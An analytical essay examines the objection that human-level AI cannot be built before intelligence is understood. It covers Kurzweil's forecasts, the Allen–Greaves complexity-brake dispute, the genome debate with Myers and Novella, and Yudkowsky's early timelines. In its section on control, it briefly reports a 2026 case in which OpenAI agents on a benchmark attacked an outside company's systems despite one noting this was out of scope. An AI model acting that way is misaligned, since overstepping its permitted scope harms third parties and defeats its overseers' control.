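# Can human-level artificial intelligence be built before intelligence is understood? The objection to Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's forecasts

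## The objection and its four versions

Human-level artificial intelligence is a computer system that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can. Many researchers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have predicted when it will arrive since the 1950s, and a common reply to forecasts of an early arrival is that nobody can recreate a mind without first understanding it. Critics often aim this reply at Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point after which machine intelligence transforms human life. It would apply as well to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who has written since the 1990s about machines smarter than people. Kurzweil looks forward to such machines and Yudkowsky now expects them to kill everyone, so their forecasts are "optimistic" only about the date.

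### The argument

Engadget's August 2016 essay *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* is a typical statement of the objection. Its writer expects computers to keep improving without a plateau, but argues that Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking assume an understanding of human intelligence that nobody has. Neuroscience and psychology offer many competing definitions of intelligence. The essay quotes the psychologists Michael Ramsay and Cecil Reynolds, who report that how genes and environment interact to produce intelligence is still poorly understood after more than a century of research. It also quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who held in 2011 that the necessary software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

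Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To build a thing, one must understand it.
2. Nobody understands intelligence, and nobody will soon.
3. So human-level AI is not near.

Premise 1 is the converse of a similar-sounding line by the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which opens Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*. Feynman's line implies that whoever understands a thing can create it, but the objection requires that whoever creates a thing understands it. A person could accept one claim and reject the other.

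Premise 2 joins a claim about present knowledge, which is mostly right, to a forecast about science. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has tried to define intelligence formally, wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that there was no general agreement on what intelligence is. But *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists some questions that mathematicians and computer scientists have already answered, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. It also says that an enormous amount is missing between what scientists know about single neurons and what everyone knows about why people act as they do.

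The forecast that nobody will soon understand intelligence needs its own evidence, which a list of competing definitions does not supply. Kurzweil disputes this part of the objection. In a 2006 remark reprinted by Engadget, he agreed that powerful hardware would not be enough and that "we need to understand the principles of operation of the human intelligence", but he expected researchers to learn those principles by reverse-engineering the brain.

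### What a builder might understand

In this objection, "understand" could apply to four things. The first is intelligence in general, which would require a theory of what lets any system, living or not, solve a wide range of problems. The second is the human brain, an organ that does this in its own way. The third is the training procedure, the steps by which engineers produce a system. The fourth is the inner workings of the finished system, the computations that lead to its answers.

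Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows that people can understand a system they build without understanding intelligence. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, anyone can open the code and see what each piece does. But its builders did not know how a grandmaster's brain picks a move, and they had no theory of general intelligence. The successful chess programs worked by searching a tree of moves and countermoves. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence.

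The argument holds only if both premises are about understanding the same thing. Premise 1 is most plausible when applied to the construction process, because an engineer has to know how to carry out the steps, while premise 2 is most plausible when applied to intelligence in general and the brain. Whether not understanding intelligence or the brain prevents construction depends on the builder's method.

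### Three routes

One route is to design the system from a theory, as engineers design aircraft using aerodynamics. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favours this route, acknowledged in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that nobody had yet set out a theory that could guide AGI design in that way, though he thought his own work made significant progress towards one.

Another route to human-level AI is to copy the brain. Kurzweil's plan was to learn the brain's principles and reuse them in software. Whole brain emulation is more literal: engineers would scan a particular brain and run its structure as a program. In principle this needs no theory of intelligence, but the engineers would still have to decide which features of the tissue matter (voltages, chemistry, the wiring alone), and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of how the brain works.

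The remaining route is to train or evolve a system. Turing (1950) proposed it partly to save labour. He guessed that a machine able to converse well would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty workers would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

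Today's systems follow a version of this plan. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds the results and passes a number on. Engineers do not choose the weights. They start with arbitrary ones, feed in an example, and measure how far the output falls from the desired one. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

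new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A network with a single weight multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the input is 2, the desired output is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The output is then 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. With more steps, the weight approaches 3. The person running the procedure had to supply the example and the measure of error, but did not have to know that the answer was "multiply by three". Training a large network repeats this procedure over billions of weights and enormous collections of text, and nobody can read the resulting rule off the weights the way one can here. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from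 the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Roitblat thinks this description gives the machine too much credit. He lists seventeen things that people contribute to a modern language system, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the choice of task and the human feedback. He lists only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines teach themselves, but it is weaker as support for premise 1. The seventeen items are engineering choices, not theories of intelligence, and engineers can make many of them by trial and error.

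### Strong, practical, recognition and control

People who raise the objection make at least four different claims. Engadget's writer makes two of them. One is that gaps in knowledge about the mind "will surely drag down the projected AI timeline". The other is that we must unlock the secrets of the mind before we can even think of recreating the brain. The first claim is about delay and the second is about impossibility, so different evidence bears on each.

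**The strong version** is that nobody can build human-level AI without first having a theory of intelligence. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, defended it in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He was sure that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he held that the field had made no progress in six decades and would make none until its members had a better philosophy of how minds create explanations. Roitblat likewise writes that "a theory of general intelligence is needed".

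One clear case of general intelligence arising without a theory would refute the strong version, which is why the argument so often turns to evolution. A proof that no training procedure could find general intelligence would establish the strong version, and it would gain some support if trained systems of every size kept stalling at the same point. The strong version does not by itself imply that human-level AI will arrive late. Deutsch thought it plausible that researchers were a single idea away from the breakthrough, since the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are so few. If that idea came next year, human-level AI might follow soon after.

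**The practical version** is that people could build human-level AI without a theory, but too slowly or expensively to meet the forecast dates. Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves made the best-known argument for delay, that brain science faces a "complexity brake." In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) points out that AI has gone through repeated cycles of confident prediction and disappointment since the 1950s, and she names our limited understanding of intelligence as one reason. Missed dates and rising costs are evidence for the practical version, and steady progress without new theory is evidence against it. Mitchell's examples of long-promised technologies include conversational companions and housekeeping robots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companion apps now have tens of millions of users, but AI systems still cannot do useful household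 work with robots.

**The recognition version** is that without an account of intelligence, nobody can tell whether a machine has it. Proposed definitions differ. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) contrasts François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills with Pei Wang's definition of it as adaptation with limited resources. Roitblat adds that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it. A system might pass a reasoning test because people had labelled every likely pattern in advance, in which case those people did the reasoning. Tests derived from theory can have the same problem. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes twelve requirements and a test for each, but warns that an engineer who knew the tests could build a system to pass them without meeting the requirements.

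If machines score well on tests but do poorly in ordinary work, that would support the recognition version, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such an "evaluation gap". Tests that reliably predicted performance on unfamiliar work would count against this version. Doubt about recognition does not support a late date, however, because if nobody can tell when a machine is intelligent, critics cannot be confident that no such machine exists.

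**The control version** is that people can build human-level AI without understanding how the finished system works, but cannot make it behave predictably. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Amodei writes that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot meaningfully predict whether it will take harmful actions they did not intend. He hopes for help from interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs.

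Unintended behaviour that survives developers' efforts to remove it is evidence for the control version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked an outside company's systems, although one agent had noted in its recorded reasoning that this was out of scope. The case shows a failure of control, but it does not show that a better understanding of the weights would have prevented it. Reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, from systems whose inner workings remained unexplained, would be evidence against the control version. A person can hold this version and still accept the earliest forecast dates.

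The four versions bear unequally on the three routes:

| Version | Design from a theory | Copy the brain | Train or evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Closes the route until someone has the theory | Closes Kurzweil's plan until the principles are known; emulation may escape | Closes the route only if training cannot find general intelligence unaided |
| Practical | Delay lasts as long as the theory takes | Delay depends on how complicated the brain proves to be | Delay depends on the cost of trial and error |
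| Recognition | Little force: the theory supplies a test | Little force for emulation: testers can compare the copy with the original person | Most force: testers have mainly behaviour to go on |
| Control | Least force: designers can read their own design | Some force: an emulation would contain workings nobody has explained | Most force: nobody chose the weights |

The strong version is most convincing against attempts to design intelligence from a theory. But most leading general-purpose systems are now built by training, and for these, defenders of the strong version have to show that training alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

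### Intelligence and consciousness

Engadget's writer begins with forecasts that machines "will develop consciousness", moves to the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence, and then returns to consciousness, complaining that an artificial brain might not have a mind. In a forecast of human-level AI, intelligence means what a system can do, whereas consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what pain feels like to the one who has it. Deutsch notes that people also use "consciousness" simply for what we lose under a general anaesthetic. The writer nearly grants the distinction between intelligence and consciousness in remarking that software will surely produce beautiful and creative things one day but may not be conscious when it does.

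A forecast about capability can come true whether or not anyone settles the question of experience. If two machines do all the same work at a human level and only one of them feels anything, both are human-level AI. Deutsch thinks the problem of subjective sensation is closely connected with the problem of AGI, and some work might require consciousness. If it does, a machine without consciousness would fail at that work, and people could observe the failure without a theory of what was missing. Turing made a similar argument in 1950, in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could converse.

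The complaint is stronger against another of Kurzweil's predictions, that people will upload their minds to computers in the 2030s. Someone considering an upload would want to know whether the copy would feel anything, and no test of the copy's abilities could settle that.

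## Kurzweil's forecast and the dispute over the brain's complexity

Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow around 2045. In a 2005 dialogue, *So what is the singularity?*, he wrote that machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the singularity as people merging with AI, using nanotechnology to connect their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, and does not claim that anything will become infinite. The objection that nobody understands intelligence applies most directly to the 2029 date, though his best-known critics criticized the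 2045 one.

### The trend behind the dates

Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In his 2001 essay *The law of accelerating returns*, he complained that most long-range forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view, expecting coming decades to bring as much change as recent ones. He expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate.

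The figure follows from an assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead, the same method would give 1,240 years.

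In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil said that the power of information technology was doubling every year and would grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of only about 34 million. Reaching a billion takes about 30 doublings, so the doubling time would have to average ten months. Kurzweil did expect it to shrink: a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) refers to "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth".

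His own later figures show slower growth than yearly doubling. He reports in the 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Yearly doubling over those roughly eighteen years would have produced a factor of about 260,000. The reported increase amounts to between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about one every sixteen months. His graph of computations per dollar since 1939 is still roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth has been exponential at a roughly steady rate for more than eighty years.

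Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who put the peak rate of technological innovation at 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, but finds him as implausible as Kurzweil. The two men were counting different things, though, and a count of innovations could fall while computers kept getting cheaper. The harder problem for a forecast of human-level AI is how cheap computing turns into intelligence.

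### Getting the software from the brain

Kurzweil treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has one chapter on matching the brain's computational capacity and another titled "Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence: How to Reverse Engineer the Human Brain". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused people like Kurzweil of assuming that the software would somehow appear. Kurzweil replied that he had "a specific and detailed scenario" for getting it, and that reverse-engineering the brain was much further along than most people realised.

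The plan starts with scanning the brain using better instruments, which show its structure and activity in finer detail. Researchers use the results to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the brain's functional modules connect. They then build working models of particular regions. Kurzweil's 2005 book covers models of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and of the regions that process sound and vision. Engineers then build AI systems that use the methods found in these models, without having to reproduce every cell.

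Kurzweil therefore accepts a version of the objection's first premise and disagrees with the critics only about timing. In 2010 he said that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, or by around 2030. He expected human-level AI at about the same time, which left engineers very little time to turn the finished science into software. They would have to add each brain region's methods to AI systems while scientists were still studying the next region.

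### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this schedule in "The Singularity Isn't Near", which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument in outline. Slightly condensed, it runs:

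1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045.
4. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves held that scientists were "just scraping the surface" of understanding the brain and would need a massive acceleration to meet Kurzweil's date. They saw no sign of one. Neuroscience had advanced irregularly, through discoveries such as long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together) and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Nobody could have predicted when these discoveries would come, and each made scientists reconsider things they thought they had settled.

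They also gave a reason to expect progress to slow, which they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of extracts and argument maps, they write that people who study a natural system more deeply typically need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and have to keep expanding their theories. Their main example was the brain, which was getting harder to understand as neuroscientists looked more closely and found more variation between neurons.

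The neurologist Steven Novella had made a similar point a year earlier in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which compared the brain with the human genome project. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first, so exponentially improving machines finished the job ahead of schedule. Novella suggested that for other problems, each 1 percent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before, though he meant these figures only as an illustration.

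Those figures show how a brake could cancel exponential growth. Suppose researchers' tools double in power every year. If every percent of a project takes the same amount of work, a team that has finished 1 percent and doubles its output each year will finish the rest in about seven years. If each percent takes ten times as much work as the last, the team's tools must become ten times more powerful before each step, which takes about 3.3 years. Progress is then a steady 1 percent every 3.3 years, and going from 50 to 60 percent takes 33 years. Kurzweil could therefore be right about the tools but wrong about the date. But nobody has measured how fast the work grows in neuroscience, and if it grows more slowly than in this example, improvements in tools could outpace it.

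Within days of Allen and Greaves's article, Lincoln Cannon, who writes about religion and technology, argued that duplicating a brain would avoid these difficulties because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand (*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, 2011). Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply with a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. Likewise, a wiring diagram of a brain shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how each one responds, how the connections change and what the circuits are for. Researchers would have to supply the missing rules before they could use the diagram to simulate the brain.

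This is a good argument that a scan alone is not enough, but a weaker one that duplication needs a theory of thought. The missing rules describe how cells and synapses behave, and biologists might learn them in a laboratory without finding out how the whole brain reasons. Experiments would have to determine how much detail a copy of the brain needs.

Allen and Greaves gave the least attention to the remaining route, building AI from scratch. They thought AI research was far from success and not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake applied there too. Most developers have since taken this route, which includes training large networks.

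Paul Allen and Mark Greaves state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. They write that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" that could bring about the singularity.

Taken alone, that sentence is the strong version of the objection. The rest of the article supports only the practical version, since Allen and Greaves allow for routes other than a science of cognition and argue that each is slow. AI Impacts concluded that they had not adequately supported their claims about speed. Allen and Greaves said that progress was slow and the goal distant, but without a measure of either, it is hard to tell whether researchers would reach the goal by a particular year.

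### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered on 19 October 2011 in *Kurzweil responds*, also published in MIT Technology Review. He began by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. In the opening paragraphs, which *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints, he said he had written the 2005 book specifically to answer critics who claimed that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces several of the points that followed.

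Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil answered that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very precisely. He argued that, similarly, individual technology projects are unpredictable while the overall trend in computing is smooth. The comparison explains how a smooth trend could arise, but it does not show that the trend will last. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from assumptions about its molecules, but nobody has a comparable derivation for technology.

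Allen and Greaves had also said that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil thought this confused a trend with the particular technology behind it. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and the approaching limit pushed researchers towards a replacement. This is a reasonable defence of the hardware trend, but it does little to support the forecast about software, because Allen and Greaves had argued that progress in hardware would not be enough even if it continued.

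Kurzweil denied that every neural circuit could be unique, because the genome is far too small to specify so many separate designs. He also said that Allen had misdescribed his plan. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how types of neurons work and how modules connect, and to use what they learned to guide the design of AI. He said the plan was never to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information.

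Kurzweil added that he was looking for biologically inspired methods to *accelerate* AI, "much of which has progressed without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. This is weaker than his 2006 claim that "we need to understand" the principles of human intelligence. If AI was already progressing without such insight, brain science might be a useful source of ideas rather than a requirement. He did not state this conclusion, but it would have been a better answer to Allen and Greaves than a promise that neuroscience would move faster.

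### The genome calculation

The argument from the genome was Kurzweil's main reason for thinking that the brain's design is manageable. It begins with the length of human DNA, about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, and it takes 2 bits to pick one of four, so:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. Because much of the genome is repetitive, he estimates that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigns about half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equates it with a million lines of computer code. Large software companies routinely maintain longer programs.

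Kurzweil puts the number of connections in the brain at around 100 trillion. Naming one neuron among some 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing just the destination of each connection would take roughly 460 trillion bytes, about 18 million times his figure for the brain's design. The genome cannot contain such a list. Kurzweil explains the difference by redundancy. He says the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats a more complicated pattern-recognising module about a billion times.

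### Myers and Novella

The calculation became notorious in August 2010, after a press report of a talk Kurzweil gave at the Singularity Summit. The report said that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, and that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, responded with an angry post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.

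Myers thought the starting point was false, because the brain's design is not in the genome. He wrote that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. In his terms, the genome is the data and the development of the organism is the program, so anyone trying to derive a brain from the genome would have to simulate all of development.

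Myers illustrated the difficulty with RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long that is active in the brain. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, he said, it would shrink to about 12 bytes of code. But nobody can tell from those bytes what RHEB does. Biologists had to find out by experiment that it acts on two protein complexes with opposite effects and helps regulate how cells multiply. The same is true of thousands of other proteins, whose functions also have to be found by experiment. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions.

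Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that Myers had mistaken the purpose of the calculation. He said he was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and had never proposed building a brain by decoding DNA. He argued that the genome "constrains the amount of information in the brain" before the brain interacts with its environment, and that although learning adds more, AI systems can learn too.

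In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers accepted that Kurzweil was not proposing to decode the genome, but still rejected the limit. He argued that a small amount of information can start a process that takes in more as it goes along, and that the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not set an upper limit on the complexity of Microsoft Word. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is also "as unique as a snowflake", with differences that matter and that the genome does not specify. He complained that Kurzweil had never said how much of the brain scientists already understood, or how much they would need to understand. Without those numbers, Myers argued, calling progress "exponential" gives no basis for predicting a date.

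Novella was more sympathetic to Kurzweil. He agreed that computer models of the brain were making progress and expected researchers to build an artificial brain eventually. But he thought Kurzweil's qualification about the environment undermined the argument, because there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also did not accept that repetition makes the cortex simple, since each copy of a module connects to the rest of the brain in its own way. He allowed that Kurzweil might have a point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field. But nobody knew how a pattern of connections in the regions that handle abstract thought amounts to a word, or even how complicated that problem was.

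### Does a short recipe make a brain easy to understand?

Part of this dispute has a clear answer. In information theory, one way to measure how much information an object contains is by the length of the shortest description from which someone could reconstruct it. Anyone reconstructing a newborn's brain could start from the genome, but would also need everything else that went into it. So, roughly:

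information in the brain ≤ genome + the egg cell and womb + sensory input + chance events in development

Kurzweil is right that there is a limit of this kind, and the genome's share of it is small, but the other terms are not zero, as Myers and Novella point out. The limit also applies only if the person doing the reconstruction already knows the physics and chemistry by which cells read DNA. These processes happen in cells without anyone describing them, but a programmer would have to write them down, and the figure of a million lines does not include that code.

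Chance may matter less than Myers suggests. Random differences between two neurons take many bits to describe, but a builder can ignore them if they don't affect what the brain can do. One heading in *The Singularity Is Near* is "Most of the Details in the Brain Are Random". If Kurzweil is right, nobody needs to copy each of those details. But to know which details are random, someone has to know which ones affect thinking, and that is part of what Kurzweil expected neuroscience to find out.

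Later research has supported Kurzweil's arithmetic more than his conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must encode rules for making them. He called this mismatch in size a "genomic bottleneck". In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one, which compressed several standard designs by several orders of magnitude. Before doing any learning of its own, the larger network in some cases performed almost as well as a fully trained one.

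So a short code can encode a good deal of ability. But the code in that experiment was a set of trained weights, and compressing a network did not explain how it worked. Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney make a related point about biology in *The Genomic Code* (2024). They reject comparing the genome to a blueprint or a program, and propose that it holds compressed variables that shape an organism only indirectly, through development. Their view is close to what Myers said about molecular tools, though it keeps Kurzweil's idea of compression.

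The larger difficulty is that a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. A standard example is Rule 110, a procedure for colouring a row of cells black or white. Each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about what the rule will eventually do from a given starting row.

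Brains may be easier to understand than that, since evolution shaped them to do useful things and they have recognisable parts, but the size of the genome does not show that they are. The size of a recipe also does not show how hard it is to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them are useless.

Kurzweil used the genome to argue that scientists would soon understand the brain, but it offers little support for that claim. It is better evidence that people might build something intelligent without understanding it. Biology produces a capable mind from a modest set of instructions followed by a great deal of learning. An engineer who wrote a short training program and supplied enough data would be doing something similar, and nobody could work out how the resulting system worked by reading it.

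### The route in 2024

By the time Kurzweil published *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI had moved closer to that second picture. In the introduction he attributes its unexpectedly early breakthroughs to "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data". His examples of powerful and flexible systems are GPT-4 and Gemini, which are large language models, networks trained on enormous collections of text. He also says that understanding of human biology is improving, but he does not credit brain scans with the breakthroughs. The 2005 book had a chapter on reverse-engineering the brain. The corresponding chapter in the 2024 book, "Reinventing Intelligence", presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a way to recreate the powers of the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in reasoning and language.

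The comparison has some basis. Artificial networks borrowed from neuroscience the idea of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and Kurzweil could fairly call that a principle of the brain's operation. But the idea is very general, and researchers had it decades before his forecast. Developers built their networks without waiting for the detailed models of brain regions that his 2005 plan relied on.

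Kurzweil has kept his dates even though his route has changed. The 2024 book keeps 2045 for the singularity, and its jacket says that AI will exceed human intelligence "by the end of this decade". Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule". The predicted change may be slightly smaller than before. The jacket of the 2005 book described an intelligence trillions of times more powerful than today's, while the 2024 jacket predicts a millionfold enhancement by 2045.

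If training produces human-level AI by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reason. The growth in computing he predicted would have mattered a great deal, because training uses so much computing power, but the brain science he thought builders would need would still be unfinished. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience accurately, but Allen and Greaves would have been wrong to assume that it would hold back AI research too.

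Two of the examples from 2010 bear on that assumption. Novella had pointed to speech recognition as a technology with diminishing returns, and Myers had noted that biologists could not yet work out a protein's folded shape from its sequence. Speech recognition then relied largely on statistical models fitted to recorded speech, and trained networks greatly improved it within a few years. For proteins, researchers had relied largely on physical simulations and statistical methods until 2020, when the AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins with close to experimental accuracy. Researchers solved both problems, which had looked too complicated to understand, without a complete theory of how people understand speech or how proteins fold. Predicting a protein's shape is still far from the complete account of its functions that Myers asked for, and neither system has anything like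 general intelligence.

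## Yudkowsky on building AI without understanding it, 1996 to 2025

People often mistake Yudkowsky for an ally of Kurzweil. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* admits that he did so in 2008 and that the conversation went badly. By then Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that builders should understand intelligence before they try to create it, which is close to what Kurzweil's critics say. But he had also forecast dates earlier than Kurzweil's 2029, and in 2025 he and Soares rejected the objection outright.

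### His dates

In *Sites*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He was 17 and summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He revised the essay several times over the next few years, and the date in it changed.

The economist Robin Hanson quoted an early version in September 1998. In the passage that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, copied out, computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035" if they keep improving at the old rate. Human-equivalent computers then take over the research. They need two years to double computing speed, but the next doubling takes them only one year because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months:

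2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing power would therefore go to infinity in about 2039. Yudkowsky called this pessimistic because it assumed machines would get faster but not think any better. Hanson objected that over the previous half-century the doubling time had not varied with the number of people working on computer hardware.

A later version gives an earlier date. Papworth's (2005) blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes Yudkowsky as combining current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to find that "the numbers match in: 2021". Yudkowsky adds that he would like to do it sooner. The version Papworth quoted and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated May 2001, open with the same question: what happens when AIs are doing the research?

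The dates 2035 and 2021 mark when computer hardware would match a brain's raw speed, and the quoted passages do not explain where the software would come from. Yudkowsky (1998), in a reply under Hanson's title, called the curve an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario. Three years later a reader calculated that the curve should go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, replied that the curve was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could start only once human-equivalent AIs were doing the research.

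Yudkowsky did believe that he could write the software. In the 1998 reply, he said that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with more than human scientific ability running "inside of five years". With much less computing power, he thought it might take ten. The following year another member of the list put the objection to him, saying that the brain contains a lot of software and specialised hardware "that we don't understand". In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied with a link to his own 343-kilobyte design for an AI. He seems to have accepted that a builder needs to understand intelligence, and to have thought that he was already well on the way to understanding it.

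His other early dates were targets. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a self-improving AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting there before someone destroyed the world with nanotechnology. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which researchers announce that they are testing an AI in July 2007. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wrote that he did not "project" a date. He would have liked 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and the institute hoped to finish in about 2008. Missing a target is less damaging than missing a forecast, but anyone who seriously sets a target must think it can be met.

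Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. On his personal website, he says he expects technology to produce minds smarter than people "very shortly", but only "on a historical scale", and that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. In a dialogue he wrote in 2021, mainly to criticise forecasts that estimate AI's arrival from biology, a character with his name says that people are bad at predicting anything more than two or three years ahead. The character makes a narrow exception for predicting that AGI will arrive at some point, which someone can do without knowing its design, who will make it or how. Yudkowsky and Soares give no year in the 2025 pages where they answer the objection.

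Yudkowsky no longer forecasts a date. The practical version of the objection is that building AI without a theory of intelligence would take too long to meet the forecasts. That applies to his 1999 targets but barely applies to what he has said since.

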